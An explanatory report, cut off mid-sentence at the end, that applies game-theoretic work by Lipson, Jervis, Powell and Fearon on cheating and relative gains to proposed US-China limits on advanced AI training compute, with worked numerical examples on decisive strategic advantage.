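# Decisive strategic advantage and the cost of being cheated in AI agreements

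## What do ozone and AI agreements ask of states, and what counts as cheating?

No world government can force states to keep their agreements, so before a government joins a treaty on arms, trade or pollution, it has to consider what will happen if it complies and a partner does not. In some fields it would lose a little money and have plenty of time to respond, but in others it might lose a war. The political scientists Charles Lipson, in the 1980s, and Robert Powell, in the 1990s, used this difference to explain why rivals find it harder to cooperate on military matters than on economic ones. Their argument is now relevant to proposals to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some people expect that the first state to build a sufficiently capable system will gain a lead that no rival could undo.

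The stakes of cheating can vary widely. In one case, a factory secretly makes CFC-11, as plants in eastern China did in the 2010s. CFC-11 is one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used it widely to make insulating foam. The factory earns some money from a cheap banned product, and its lawful competitors lose some sales. The damage to the ozone layer builds up over years and affects every country, including the cheater's own, but the cheating doesn't make any country easier to invade.

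A government might cheat on an AI agreement by secretly training a system beyond the agreed limit, and it alone may benefit. The system might bring faster economic growth, better cyberweapons or, at the extreme, a way to disarm rivals. States that kept the agreement will have held back their own research, so complying will have left them weaker. People disagree about whether AI could let a state disarm its rivals, but a government has to weigh that possibility before signing.

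### The duties under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. The original schedule, in *Article 2* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required each country to freeze its production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut both to 80 per cent of those levels from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Producers could exceed the production limit by 10 per cent, later 15, mainly to supply developing countries. The parties could tighten the schedule by a two-thirds vote that also bound those who voted against it, and they soon agreed on much deeper cuts. UNEP's *Article 2A*, the revised version, lowered the limit to 25 per cent in 1994 and zero in 1996, except for uses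 that the parties agree are essential. The last allowance for supplying developing countries ended in 2010. Members must also report their data and control trade with countries outside the treaty, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

These duties fall on states. Each party must "ensure" that its national total stays under the limit, so a hidden factory can put its country in breach even if the government does not know about it. In the early years, a factory's output broke the treaty only if it pushed the national total over the ceiling, and some countries could lawfully transfer part of their production allowance to others. Now that the ceiling is zero, any new production is a violation unless it is exempt, as with CFCs that a plant turns entirely into other chemicals.

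### What a limit on advanced AI would require

The vocabulary for AI is less settled. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. "Advanced AI" covers both. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, measured in chips or arithmetic operations.

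Most of the obligations an AI treaty would place on states concern compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, and about 1,600 would reach the ban threshold in the same time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have prohibited it. The drafters would prefer to limit what a system can do, but they chose compute because it is easier to define and measure.

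The choice to limit compute affects what counts as cheating. A laboratory that finds a way to train a better model with less compute complies with the limit but defeats its purpose. The ozone treaty has less of this problem, because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same harm whoever makes it and however it is made.

As of early December 2026, no binding limit on AI development exists between the United States and China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted. They did establish a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, although the White House did not define an incident, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In November they met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should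 always take part in military decisions that use AI. The source for this is the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whose account appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out. Either country could train a vastly larger model tomorrow without breaking any of these promises. (Both governments have agreed to say "super intelligence" where most people say AI, so the phrase in their statements does not imply a system far above human level.)

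### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists usually model cheating as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep an agreement or cheat. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the same table applies to the other player.

| | Partner keeps the agreement | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps the agreement** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
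| **State cheats** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the partner complies, the state gets 3 by complying and 5 by cheating. If the partner cheats, the state gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. The state does better by cheating in both cases, and the partner can reason the same way, so both cheat and get 1 each instead of 3. The numbers are illustrative, and any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0) make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players meet repeatedly, theorists also require that 2R exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other.

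The table shows two motives for breaking an agreement, greed and fear. The difference between T and R measures greed, because a state gains 2 by cheating a partner that complies. The difference between P and S measures fear, because a state does better by 1 if it cheats when its partner also cheats. A government that doesn't want to exploit anyone may still break an agreement out of fear.

The two opening cases also differ in S, and Lipson's argument depends on how low S can fall. If a country gives up CFCs while a foreign factory goes on making them, it has paid for more expensive substitutes and the ozone layer is slightly thinner than it expected, but it is not much worse off than if everyone had cheated. If a country gives up advanced AI while a rival goes on building it, S might be far below every other number in the table.

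Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In their view, racing invites a war between great powers, raises the risk of losing control of the system, and gives dangerous power to whoever runs it at home. A well-informed state would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if it believed that others were going to. R then exceeds T in the table, which removes greed as a motive for racing but leaves fear, because a state that holds back while a rival races still gets the worst result. How much a state loses by being exploited thus matters in either game, though a trust dilemma is easier to escape, since each side needs only enough confidence in the other.

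### Being cheated and gaining less

A government can also dislike an agreement that it expects everyone to honour. If both parties keep a deal, one state might gain 3 and its rival 5. The first state is then better off in absolute terms, but it has lost 2 relative to its rival. The payoff table doesn't show this possibility because both parties receive the same payoff, R.

People often confuse the worry about an uneven bargain with the fear of being cheated, but the remedies differ. Better inspection helps against cheating but does nothing about an uneven bargain, which calls for different terms or compensation. In remarks in September, for example, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Perfect Chinese compliance would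 not meet that concern. An equal ceiling on training could erase the United States' lead even if both countries observed it, because it would hold back the leading country more. China might have the opposite complaint, that a ceiling would freeze it in second place.

In ordinary commerce, a government often has little reason to care what its partner gains, as long as its own people are better off. It has more reason to care when the partner can turn its extra gains into weapons and use them, or credibly threaten to. A relative loss today then becomes an absolute loss later, in territory or in concessions made under threat. Powell's work makes this link between gains and force precise. Cheating is also more dangerous in these conditions, because it produces the widest gap in the table, 5 against 0, while the victim expects 3 for each side. The profits of an illegal CFC plant are too small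 to shift a military balance, but the fear about AI is that the forbidden product might itself be the weapon, or the means of designing one.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme form of such a gap a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defined it as a lead, in technology and other things, large enough for complete world domination. He was writing about a project to build machine intelligence, but later writers apply the term to states. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the idea is relative to one's rivals, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a nuclear power can devastate its enemies without being able to rule them or stop them from striking back.

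Definitions of decisive strategic advantage differ. Katzke and Futerman speak of a decisive military advantage over states that lack superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The idea can be separated into three claims, that the lead is decisive, that it arrives quickly and that it lasts, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

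Whether a lead is decisive depends above all on nuclear weapons. A state that can still destroy an attacker's cities in response keeps its independence, even if its software is poor. Katzke and Futerman therefore make defeating nuclear deterrence a condition of the advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone could meet this condition, because the holder of the advantage would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and many technical things would have to go right at once. For an agreement, this claim determines how low S can be.

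How fast AI improves is a separate question from whether a lead becomes decisive. AI might improve abruptly at mathematics or programming and leave missile submarines as hard to find as before. A lead might also grow slowly and still become decisive if nobody interfered. Katzke and Futerman allow for that but think it unlikely, since rivals who saw the lead coming could start their own projects, or use coercion or force to halt the leader's. Speed determines how long a cheated state has to respond. It can resume its own programme and recover much of what it lost if it has years of warning, but it may have no useful response if it has only weeks.

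The American nuclear monopoly, which began in 1945 and ended with the first Soviet test in 1949, shows that a lead can arrive suddenly and not last. It is harder to say whether the monopoly was ever decisive. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had nuclear weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

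The duration of a lead in AI matters because the usual response to cheating is to punish it later. Rivals can do that if they eventually catch up with the cheater, but not if its lead is permanent. How long a lead lasts is not wholly independent of whether it is decisive, though, because a state with a decisive but temporary lead could try to make it permanent by disarming its rivals. A short lead is therefore reassuring only if its holder cannot or will not do this before the lead fades.

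Governments have to act on their own estimates, and a mistaken estimate can affect an agreement as much as a correct one. Patell and Guest warn that a state might take extreme preventive action against a rival's AI programme because it fears a decisive advantage that was never technically possible. They also see some room for reassurance, since a government that expects the lead to be temporary needs to trust its rival's restraint only until the balance changes.

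## Why do rivals cooperate less when being cheated could ruin them?

By the early 1980s, governments had many more rules and standing arrangements for trade and money than for military affairs. In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), Lipson looked for the cause in what happens to a state that cooperates and gets nothing in return. The lack of a world government could not explain the difference, because no higher authority enforces trade agreements either.

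Trading partners and military rivals can both gain from a deal, and both have reasons to cheat, so the Prisoner's Dilemma can describe either pair. But an unreciprocated concession can do more harm between military rivals. If a government cuts a tariff and its partner's market stays closed, it loses some revenue and angers some manufacturers, and it can restore the tariff the next year. A government that scraps missiles while its rival secretly builds them may immediately suffer a grave loss and have no later chance to correct the mistake.

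Missing a violation is more dangerous in security affairs for the same reason. Overlooking a hidden subsidy costs an industry some sales, but overlooking a missile programme may leave a country open to attack. Lipson called monitoring a recurrent obstacle to security cooperation and pointed to SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, whose opponents stressed how hard it would be to check Soviet compliance. He traced the difficulty to the weapons themselves, the treaty's provisions and the limits of surveillance without inspectors on the ground. He also saw a vicious circle in which each superpower's growing fear of a pre-emptive strike made cooperation on strategic weapons harder just when they most needed it.

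A decade later, Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, used Lipson's argument against the hope that international institutions could keep the peace. Mearsheimer is a realist, meaning he holds that states compete for power because no authority stands above them. He argued that weapons allow rapid shifts in the balance of power, which can give a cheater a window in which to defeat its victim. He borrowed Lipson's phrase for this danger, "swift, decisive defection". The usual advice to accept an occasional setback for the sake of later gains fails when the first setback would destroy the state.

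### The price of misplaced trust

Lipson drew on Robert Jervis, who had asked what makes wary states more or less likely to cooperate. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gave three kinds of answer, which can be stated using the payoffs in the table above. Cooperation becomes more likely if the reward R rises or the sucker's payoff S becomes less painful, if the temptation T falls or the punishment P becomes more painful, and if each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. The security dilemma is the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, which is greater when S is low, drove this dilemma more strongly than anything else.

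Jervis illustrated that fear with the story of a group of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who must eat today to survive is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he trusts his companions a good deal, because he will starve if he is wrong about them.

A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its partner does and respond afterwards, so it need not treat every ambiguous sign as a threat. Jervis contrasted Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea and politically stable, could let an aggressor on the Continent reveal itself and still have time to stop it. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would already be in serious danger by the time an aggressor revealed itself, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries'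 affairs. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb also depended on whether the country could survive falling behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

According to Jervis, the best situation is one in which a state loses little if its partner cheats but suffers heavily over time if cooperation collapses. The state then has a strong reason to keep the arrangement alive and little reason to abandon it at the first suspicion. Lipson quoted this passage in a footnote and added his own judgement ("I think") that such situations were more common in economic affairs. This claim is central to his case. Most trade deals meet both conditions, but many military ones don't.

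Governments act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. In a 1903 memorandum that Jervis reprinted, a British army officer compared the outcomes of building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If both Britain and Russia built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The officer concluded that Britain should build, but he had left out the possibility that neither country would. Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

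### How repetition sustains cooperation

Cheating is the better choice in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but most states expect to deal with each other again. In *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1981) studied the repeated game using computer tournaments and models of how strategies spread through a population. One successful strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In *Citation Classic Commentary*, Axelrod (1992) summarised this work as showing that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge among egoists and remain stable if "the shadow of the future" is long enough.

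Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a state values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is lower when the state is more impatient or the relationship is more likely to end for some outside reason. A payoff of x in every round is then worth x + wx + w²x + …, which adds up to x/(1 − w).

Suppose that the partner keeps the agreement until someone cheats it and then cheats in every later round. A state that keeps the agreement receives R each time, worth R/(1 − w). A state that cheats receives T once and P from then on, worth T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both by (1 − w) turns them into averages per round, and keeping the agreement is at least as good when

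R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, which rearranges to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what the cheater gains today, and the bottom is the gap between the best payoff and the punishment payoff. With the earlier numbers (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the condition is w ≥ 2/4, so the future must count at least half as much as the present. At a weight of 0.9, cooperation is worth an average of 3 per round and cheating only 1.4. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than permanent retaliation, so a cheater could exploit it by alternating between cheating and complying. Preventing this requires w to also be at least (T − R)/(R − S), or about 0.67 here.

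S, the payoff from being cheated, does not appear in the condition for permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation. The victim receives S for only one round before retaliating, and one bad round matters little over a long relationship. A low S becomes a serious obstacle to cooperation when the harm is enormous or lasts beyond the round in which the cheating happened.

Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), set out conditions for the repeated game to apply. States must expect to keep dealing with each other. He thought this was easy to satisfy in international politics, with the possible exception of global nuclear war. They must also care enough about later payoffs, and leaders in their final term may not. His most restrictive condition was that the payoffs stay roughly the same, so that a move in one round doesn't alter later rounds. A successful surprise attack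 breaks this condition because it changes what the victim can do next.

Lipson noted that tit-for-tat is stable only if retaliation is prompt, and a government can't retaliate promptly against cheating it has not noticed. It may also find it hard to change course. Oye observed that arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon, and protected industries resist the removal of import barriers, even in return for a concession from the other side.

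### When cheating can end the game

A small extension of the model shows how much cooperation depends on whether the victim survives being cheated. The extension is this report's own illustration, not a result from Lipson or Axelrod, and its numbers are not estimates for any real rivalry.

Keep the same payoffs and a future weight of 0.9. A state that cheats while its partner complies goes undetected for one round. With probability q that first move wins outright, after which the winner receives 5 and the loser 0 in every later round. Otherwise the victim survives and retaliates, and both receive 1 from then on. The cheater's average payoff is

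0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × [5q + 1 × (1 − q)] = 1.4 + 3.6q.

Keeping the agreement still yields 3, so retaliation deters cheating only if 3 is at least 1.4 + 3.6q, which means q, the probability of outright victory, must stay below about 0.44. The general condition is w(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is the old condition with w, the weight on the future, multiplied by 1 − q, the chance that the victim can still strike back. Even if both governments valued the distant future as highly as the present, the limit on q would rise only to 0.5, because a more patient cheater also values a permanent victory more.

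Below that limit, a state still has to decide whether to trust its partner. Suppose the partner is either honest, and keeps the deal until cheated, or dishonest, and cheats from the start. If both sides cheat in the first round, neither wins outright and each receives a payoff of 1 in every round.

With an honest partner, a state receives 3 by cooperating and 1.4 + 3.6q by cheating, so it gains 1.6 − 3.6q by cooperating. With a dishonest partner, a state that cooperates receives nothing in the first round and then 1 per round if it survives, for an average of 0.9(1 − q). It would have received 1 by cheating, so it loses 0.1 + 0.9q by cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice if the probability of an honest partner is at least (0.1 + 0.9q)/(1.7 − 2.7q).

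| Chance that undetected cheating wins outright (q) | Gain from trusting an honest partner | Loss from trusting a cheater | Probability of honesty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 74% |

When cheating can't win outright, a state should try cooperating even with a partner that is very probably dishonest, because it risks one poor round for the chance of a long run of good ones. At q = 0.4, it needs to be about three-quarters sure that the partner is honest. At q = 0.44 it needs to be certain, and above that it does better by cheating even a partner it knows to be honest. The trust required rises slowly at first and then steeply, so a modest change in beliefs about the technology could wreck an agreement that had looked safe.

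Several of these results depend on the value of victory. In the example, the winner gets 5 in every later round, which assumes that domination is worth more than permanent peaceful cooperation. If victory brought only 3 per round, as it might for a government that wants only safety, the limit on q would rise to about 0.89, and the trust needed at q = 0.4 would fall from 74 per cent to 34 per cent.

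Defeat is mild in the example, since the loser's payoff of 0 is only one point below the payoff from mutual cheating. If defeat instead meant −10 in every later round, which is closer to ruin, the limit of 0.44 would stay the same, because the cheater's calculation does not include the loser's payoff. But the trust needed would rise from 13 to 47 per cent at q = 0.1, and from 42 to 86 per cent at q = 0.3. A small chance of a catastrophic betrayal can thus deter a state from cooperating even when its partner has no good reason to cheat.

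The payoff from mutual cheating, P, matters too. If P were also 0, the same as the payoff from defeat, a state would lose nothing by trying cooperation first. Any chance that its partner was honest would then be enough to justify cooperating, as long as q stayed below about 0.56. Jervis had this in mind when he argued that cooperation is more likely if its breakdown would be very damaging. Katzke and Futerman think a race for superintelligence would itself be disastrous, which in these terms means that P is very low.

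The example also treats q as fixed, but governments can sometimes change it. Inspection can expose a violation before it is complete, leaving the cheater a smaller lead to exploit. Jervis also recommended breaking a large transaction into a series of smaller ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct and risks little at each step. A state can even gain by making its rival harder to defeat. Around 1960, some American defence analysts argued that both superpowers would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. An American first strike would then have been less likely to succeed, so Soviet leaders would have had less reason to fear one. But Jervis acknowledged that a well-protected rival is harder to coerce and may use its safety as cover for hostile acts elsewhere.

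### Ruinous trade deals and trivial arms violations

One objection to Lipson's division is that some economic betrayals do immediate and lasting damage, while plenty of cheating on military matters changes nothing important. Oye gave examples of both. Under a gold-exchange standard, governments hold one another's currencies as reserves. A country that devalues can immediately cut the value of its partners' reserves, and later retaliation doesn't restore the loss. Each holder therefore has reason to sell first, much as each side in a military crisis may have reason to shoot first. Oye compared military budgets, by contrast, to a repeated game, because one year's increase shifts the balance only slightly and a rival can respond in its next budget.

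Lipson allowed for exceptions, mainly in monetary affairs. He thought the most notable was the United States' decision on 15 August 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold. Reconnaissance satellites are an exception of the opposite kind. They were central to the Cold War rivalry, but the threat of retaliation could protect both sides, because a superpower that shot down a satellite could expect to lose one of its own.

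Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin, who defended the view that international institutions help states cooperate, rejected a sharp distinction between economics and security. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), they argued that one framework should cover both, because institutions help chiefly by providing information. A government that always assumes the worst about its rivals gives up good outcomes to avoid terrible ones, and better information would let it take more of the risks worth taking. Mearsheimer also doubted the distinction, but his reason was that economic strength pays for military strength.

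In the worked example, a government that assumes the worst puts the probability of honesty at zero, so it never cooperates, even at q = 0, where a 6 per cent chance of honesty would be enough. Information that raises its estimate to a realistic level could save many agreements. When q is above 0.44, however, the temptation is too strong whatever the partner's record, so information can save an agreement only if it also arrives early enough to reduce q. Keohane and Martin's remedy therefore works well when fear is exaggerated, but much less well when there is a real chance of decisive victory.

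The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute Lipson's mechanism. Cooperation is hard when betrayal does severe damage before the victim can respond. This is more common in military affairs, so the label "security" is useful only as a first guess about how hard cooperation will be. The label is even less useful for AI. A limit on training runs regulates chips, data centres and commercial software, and if it were breached, a rival might lose only some market share. A breach would resemble a surprise attack only if the forbidden system gave the cheater a substantial chance of winning outright before anyone could react.

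## When does a rival's gain become a military threat?

A state can lose ground to a partner that never cheats if the partner gets more out of their agreement and turns the difference into military strength. In the 1980s, scholars of international relations disagreed about how much this worry affects what states do. Joseph Grieco, a realist, argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states always care how their gains compare with a partner's. Institutionalists such as Keohane mostly assumed that states judge an agreement by how much they gain themselves.

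Grieco expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the gap bothers it. If a deal gives one state 3 and its rival 5, the first state's satisfaction is 3 − 2k, so it will refuse if k exceeds 1.5. Grieco expected k to be larger towards an old adversary than towards an ally, and larger in military matters than in economic ones, but he thought it was always above zero.

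Powell thought that both camps had misplaced their disagreement by assuming that states behave differently because they want different things. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) presents a simple game in which states always want as much as possible for themselves and only their circumstances change. Economists treat firms this way. They assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both maximise profit, and they attribute the monopolist's higher price to its market rather than to greater greed. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), which recounts this comparison, adds that watching what states do can't settle a quarrel over what to assume about their wishes.

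### The same deal with cheap and costly wars

In Powell's account, whether a rival's gain is a threat depends mostly on how much states would lose by fighting. If they would lose so much that nobody would start a war, a rival's extra gains cannot hurt a state, and it can judge a deal by what it receives. If the losses are small enough that a slight advantage makes an attack worthwhile, a state that accepts the smaller share of a deal may be helping its rival defeat it. It then acts as if it cared about relative gains, although it only wants to keep what it has.

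A simple example, which is not Powell's, shows how a rival's gain can become a military threat. Two states each hold territory worth 100, and each would have an even chance of winning a war. The winner would take all the territory, and each state would lose c by fighting. Neither attacks, because an even chance of holding 200 is worth only the 100 each already has, and fighting would reduce that by c. Now suppose a trade deal would give the first state 3 and the second state 5, and the second could use its larger gain to raise its chance of victory to 55 per cent.

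After the deal, the second state has 105 if it stays at peace. If it attacks, it can expect 55 per cent of 208, or 114.4, minus the cost of war, c. It therefore gains by attacking if c is below 9.4. If c is 20, the second state stays at peace and the first should sign, since it ends up with 103 instead of 100. If c is 5, the second state attacks and the first can expect only 88.6 (45 per cent of 208, minus 5), so the first should turn down the deal, even though it would be richer under the deal if peace held.

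Powell tries to explain why states care about relative gains, whereas Grieco treated that concern as part of what a state is. Powell's explanation can also be tested. If he is right, the concern should fade where force is out of the question, even between countries that dislike each other.

In a published exchange, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons for a state to worry about a partner's gains (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*). Such reasons clearly exist. For instance, a government may fear depending on a foreign supplier that would never invade it. But these other fears usually concern bad terms or lost influence, which a state can survive. Powell's mechanism covers the cases in which being cheated could ruin a state.

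*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* makes a stronger claim, drawn from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. When two states divide something they both want, more for one always means less for the other, so every gain is relative. In 1993, China and India agreed to respect the existing line along their disputed border. India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. The claim is right about the border itself, but an agreement to limit weapons also saves both sides money, and neither side's saving comes at the other's expense. The two sides must still work out how much they can safely save.

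### How far two rivals can disarm

The political scientist James Fearon addressed this question in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) with a model in which two states repeatedly choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. Arms deter attack, can take territory, and give a state more weight in settling its other disputes with the rival. Both states would be better off spending less, and they can agree to do so, but only down to a limit that Fearon called the war constraint. Below that limit, one of them would do better by rearming quickly and attacking than by staying at peace.

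A later extension of the model, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, lays out payoffs from which the limit is easy to derive. Each state has resources worth 1 per round and spends a share a of them on arms. The disputed issues are worth g, and two equally armed states split them. In peace, each state therefore receives

1 − a + g/2 per round.

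After a war, the loser gets nothing in any later round. The winner gets all of the disputed issues and some value v from ruling the loser's territory, and it no longer has to pay for arms because it has no rival. It also bears the cost of the war, c, which the model spreads over all later rounds. Victory is therefore worth 1 + g + v − c per round.

Suppose that both states care about the future almost as much as the present. A state that plans to attack will then put everything it has into arms for one round, because the expense hardly matters beside what follows. Let p be its chance of winning against a rival that still has only the agreed level of arms. Peace holds if

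1 − a + g/2 ≥ p(1 + g + v − c).

This is the simplest form of the war constraint. The left side is the value of keeping the agreement, and the right side is the value of breaking it and attacking.

Repeated dealings between states don't relax this limit. The threat that a rival will rearm in later rounds can deter a state from exceeding the agreed level to get a better split of the disputed issues, but it cannot deter an attack that would leave no rival to rearm.

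More arms have two opposite effects on the constraint. They lower p, because a better-armed rival is harder to beat, but they also lower the value of peace to the state that bought them, because the money is gone. A state that spends heavily to deter its neighbour has less to lose by fighting, so the neighbour has to arm more heavily against it, which makes peace worth less to the neighbour too. Fearon stressed that each state may know exactly what the other wants and still be unable to disarm, whereas in the usual account of the security dilemma, states arm because they can't tell whether a rival is hostile.

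### When attack becomes easier

The room for restraint shrinks as attack becomes easier. The following example uses invented numbers to show the shape of that relationship. Let g = 0.2, v = 0.5 and c = 0.5, so that victory is worth 1.2 per round and completely disarmed peace would be worth 1.1. A common formula for the attacker's chance of winning is p = m/(m + a), where m measures how much the technology favours the attacker. If both sides have equal arms, their chances are equal when m is 1, and the defender is favoured when m is lower.

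| Attacker's chance against an equally armed rival | Least each state must spend on arms | Attacker's chance after a breakout from that level |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (m = 0.1) | 1% of resources | 91% |
| 17% (m = 0.2) | 2% | 90% |
| 29% (m = 0.4) | 6% | 86% |
| 33% (m = 0.5) | 10% | 83% |
| 38% (m = 0.6) | 20% | 75% |
| 39% (m = 0.65) | No level is enough | – |

When defence is strong, the two states can come close to disarming. As m rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the minimum they must spend on arms to keep the peace doubles, and just above 0.6 no amount of spending is enough. This happens even though the defender would still win most wars between equals, because an attacker that breaks out of an agreement strikes a rival that kept its arms low as promised. An arms agreement should therefore be judged by the attacker's chance of victory after a sprint that the other side has not matched, rather than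 by which side would win a war today.

The last column shows the loop's effect. At the 10 per cent level, peace is worth 1.0 per round, so an attack is worthwhile only if it is more than 83 per cent likely to succeed. At the 20 per cent level, peace is worth 0.9, and the threshold falls to 75 per cent.

The value of winning matters as much as the chance of winning. If ruling the loser's territory were worth 0.4 instead of 0.5, certain victory would be worth no more than disarmed peace, and both states could give up arms entirely, no matter how easy it was to attack. A higher cost of war, c, has the same effect. A nuclear power that can still retaliate raises c enormously, so an advantage that would once have been decisive may be useless.

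### Can an easier attack leave states better off?

Fearon mainly asked when peace can last. Bressler and colleagues then asked what happens in his model once peace fails. They found that states' welfare is highest when defence has a strong advantage, falls as attack becomes easier, and partly recovers when attack becomes very easy.

The fall occurs because military spending rises until deterrence breaks down, as described above. The recovery has two causes. First, an extra weapon changes the odds of victory most when attack and defence are evenly balanced, so states spend most then. If the attacker has a large advantage, striking first matters more than having the bigger army, and both sides buy fewer weapons. Second, wars are shorter because fewer campaigns end in stalemate and lead to another. After the war, the winner has absorbed its rival and no longer needs arms against it.

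Their examples include Japan's civil war, which began about 1467 and lasted more than a century. Warlords could raid their neighbours but could rarely hold large territories, so the fighting went on until three successive leaders, with better-organised armies and new technology, conquered the whole country. This led to more than 250 years of peace. In China, the state of Qin ended another long period of warring states in 221 BC after a nine-year campaign, helped by improvements in siege warfare.

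This result reflects an old idea, which Kant described in 1795, that a state may rationally prefer a war to an endless and expensive peace. But the result gives little comfort to a government deciding whether to sign an agreement. The two states in the model are identical, and their welfare is what each can expect before anyone knows who will win. That expectation averages the winner's payoff with the loser's, which is zero, so it won't reassure a government that fears losing.

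The recovery also depends on decisive wars doing little damage. That is roughly true in the model, where a war is a series of operations and does less damage when there are fewer operations. But a war between nuclear powers could be over in an hour and still be the most destructive in history. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution, holding that strong defence is best and that voluntary union is better than conquest because it removes the rivalry without a war. The U-shape is most useful for locating the worst case, a middling advantage that is large enough to keep everyone armed but too small to decide a war quickly. An agreement to limit arms would be most valuable in that region, but the war constraint there leaves little room for one.

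### Why a sudden shift can cause a war that nobody misjudged

In Fearon's model, the danger comes from a state that could win by breaking out. A state that is about to become weaker may also start a war, even if its rival has broken no promise. Powell analysed this problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), using a general condition from his 2004 article. There he had found the same pattern in models of coups, secessionist civil wars and politicians who, before losing office, restrict what an agency can do. In each model, the parties must repeatedly divide something but can't commit to future shares, and what each could get by using its power changes over time.

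Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every round. Either can start a war, which permanently destroys a tenth of the benefit and gives the rest to the winner. Today each has an even chance of winning. Both know that from the next round onwards the rising state will have an 80 per cent chance, perhaps because a new weapon will be ready. As in the earlier examples, the future has a weight of 0.9.

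From the next round, the rising state could expect 0.72 per round by fighting (80 per cent of 0.9), so it will accept nothing less. The declining state can then get at most 0.28 per round. Even if the rising state hands over the whole benefit today, the declining state's average payoff is only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.35. The declining state therefore fights now, because it can expect 0.45 by doing so.

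Each side has read the other correctly. Both would prefer a permanent even split, which would give each 0.5. The rising state may sincerely offer one, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand more, and nothing can hold it to the offer.

The general condition for war is

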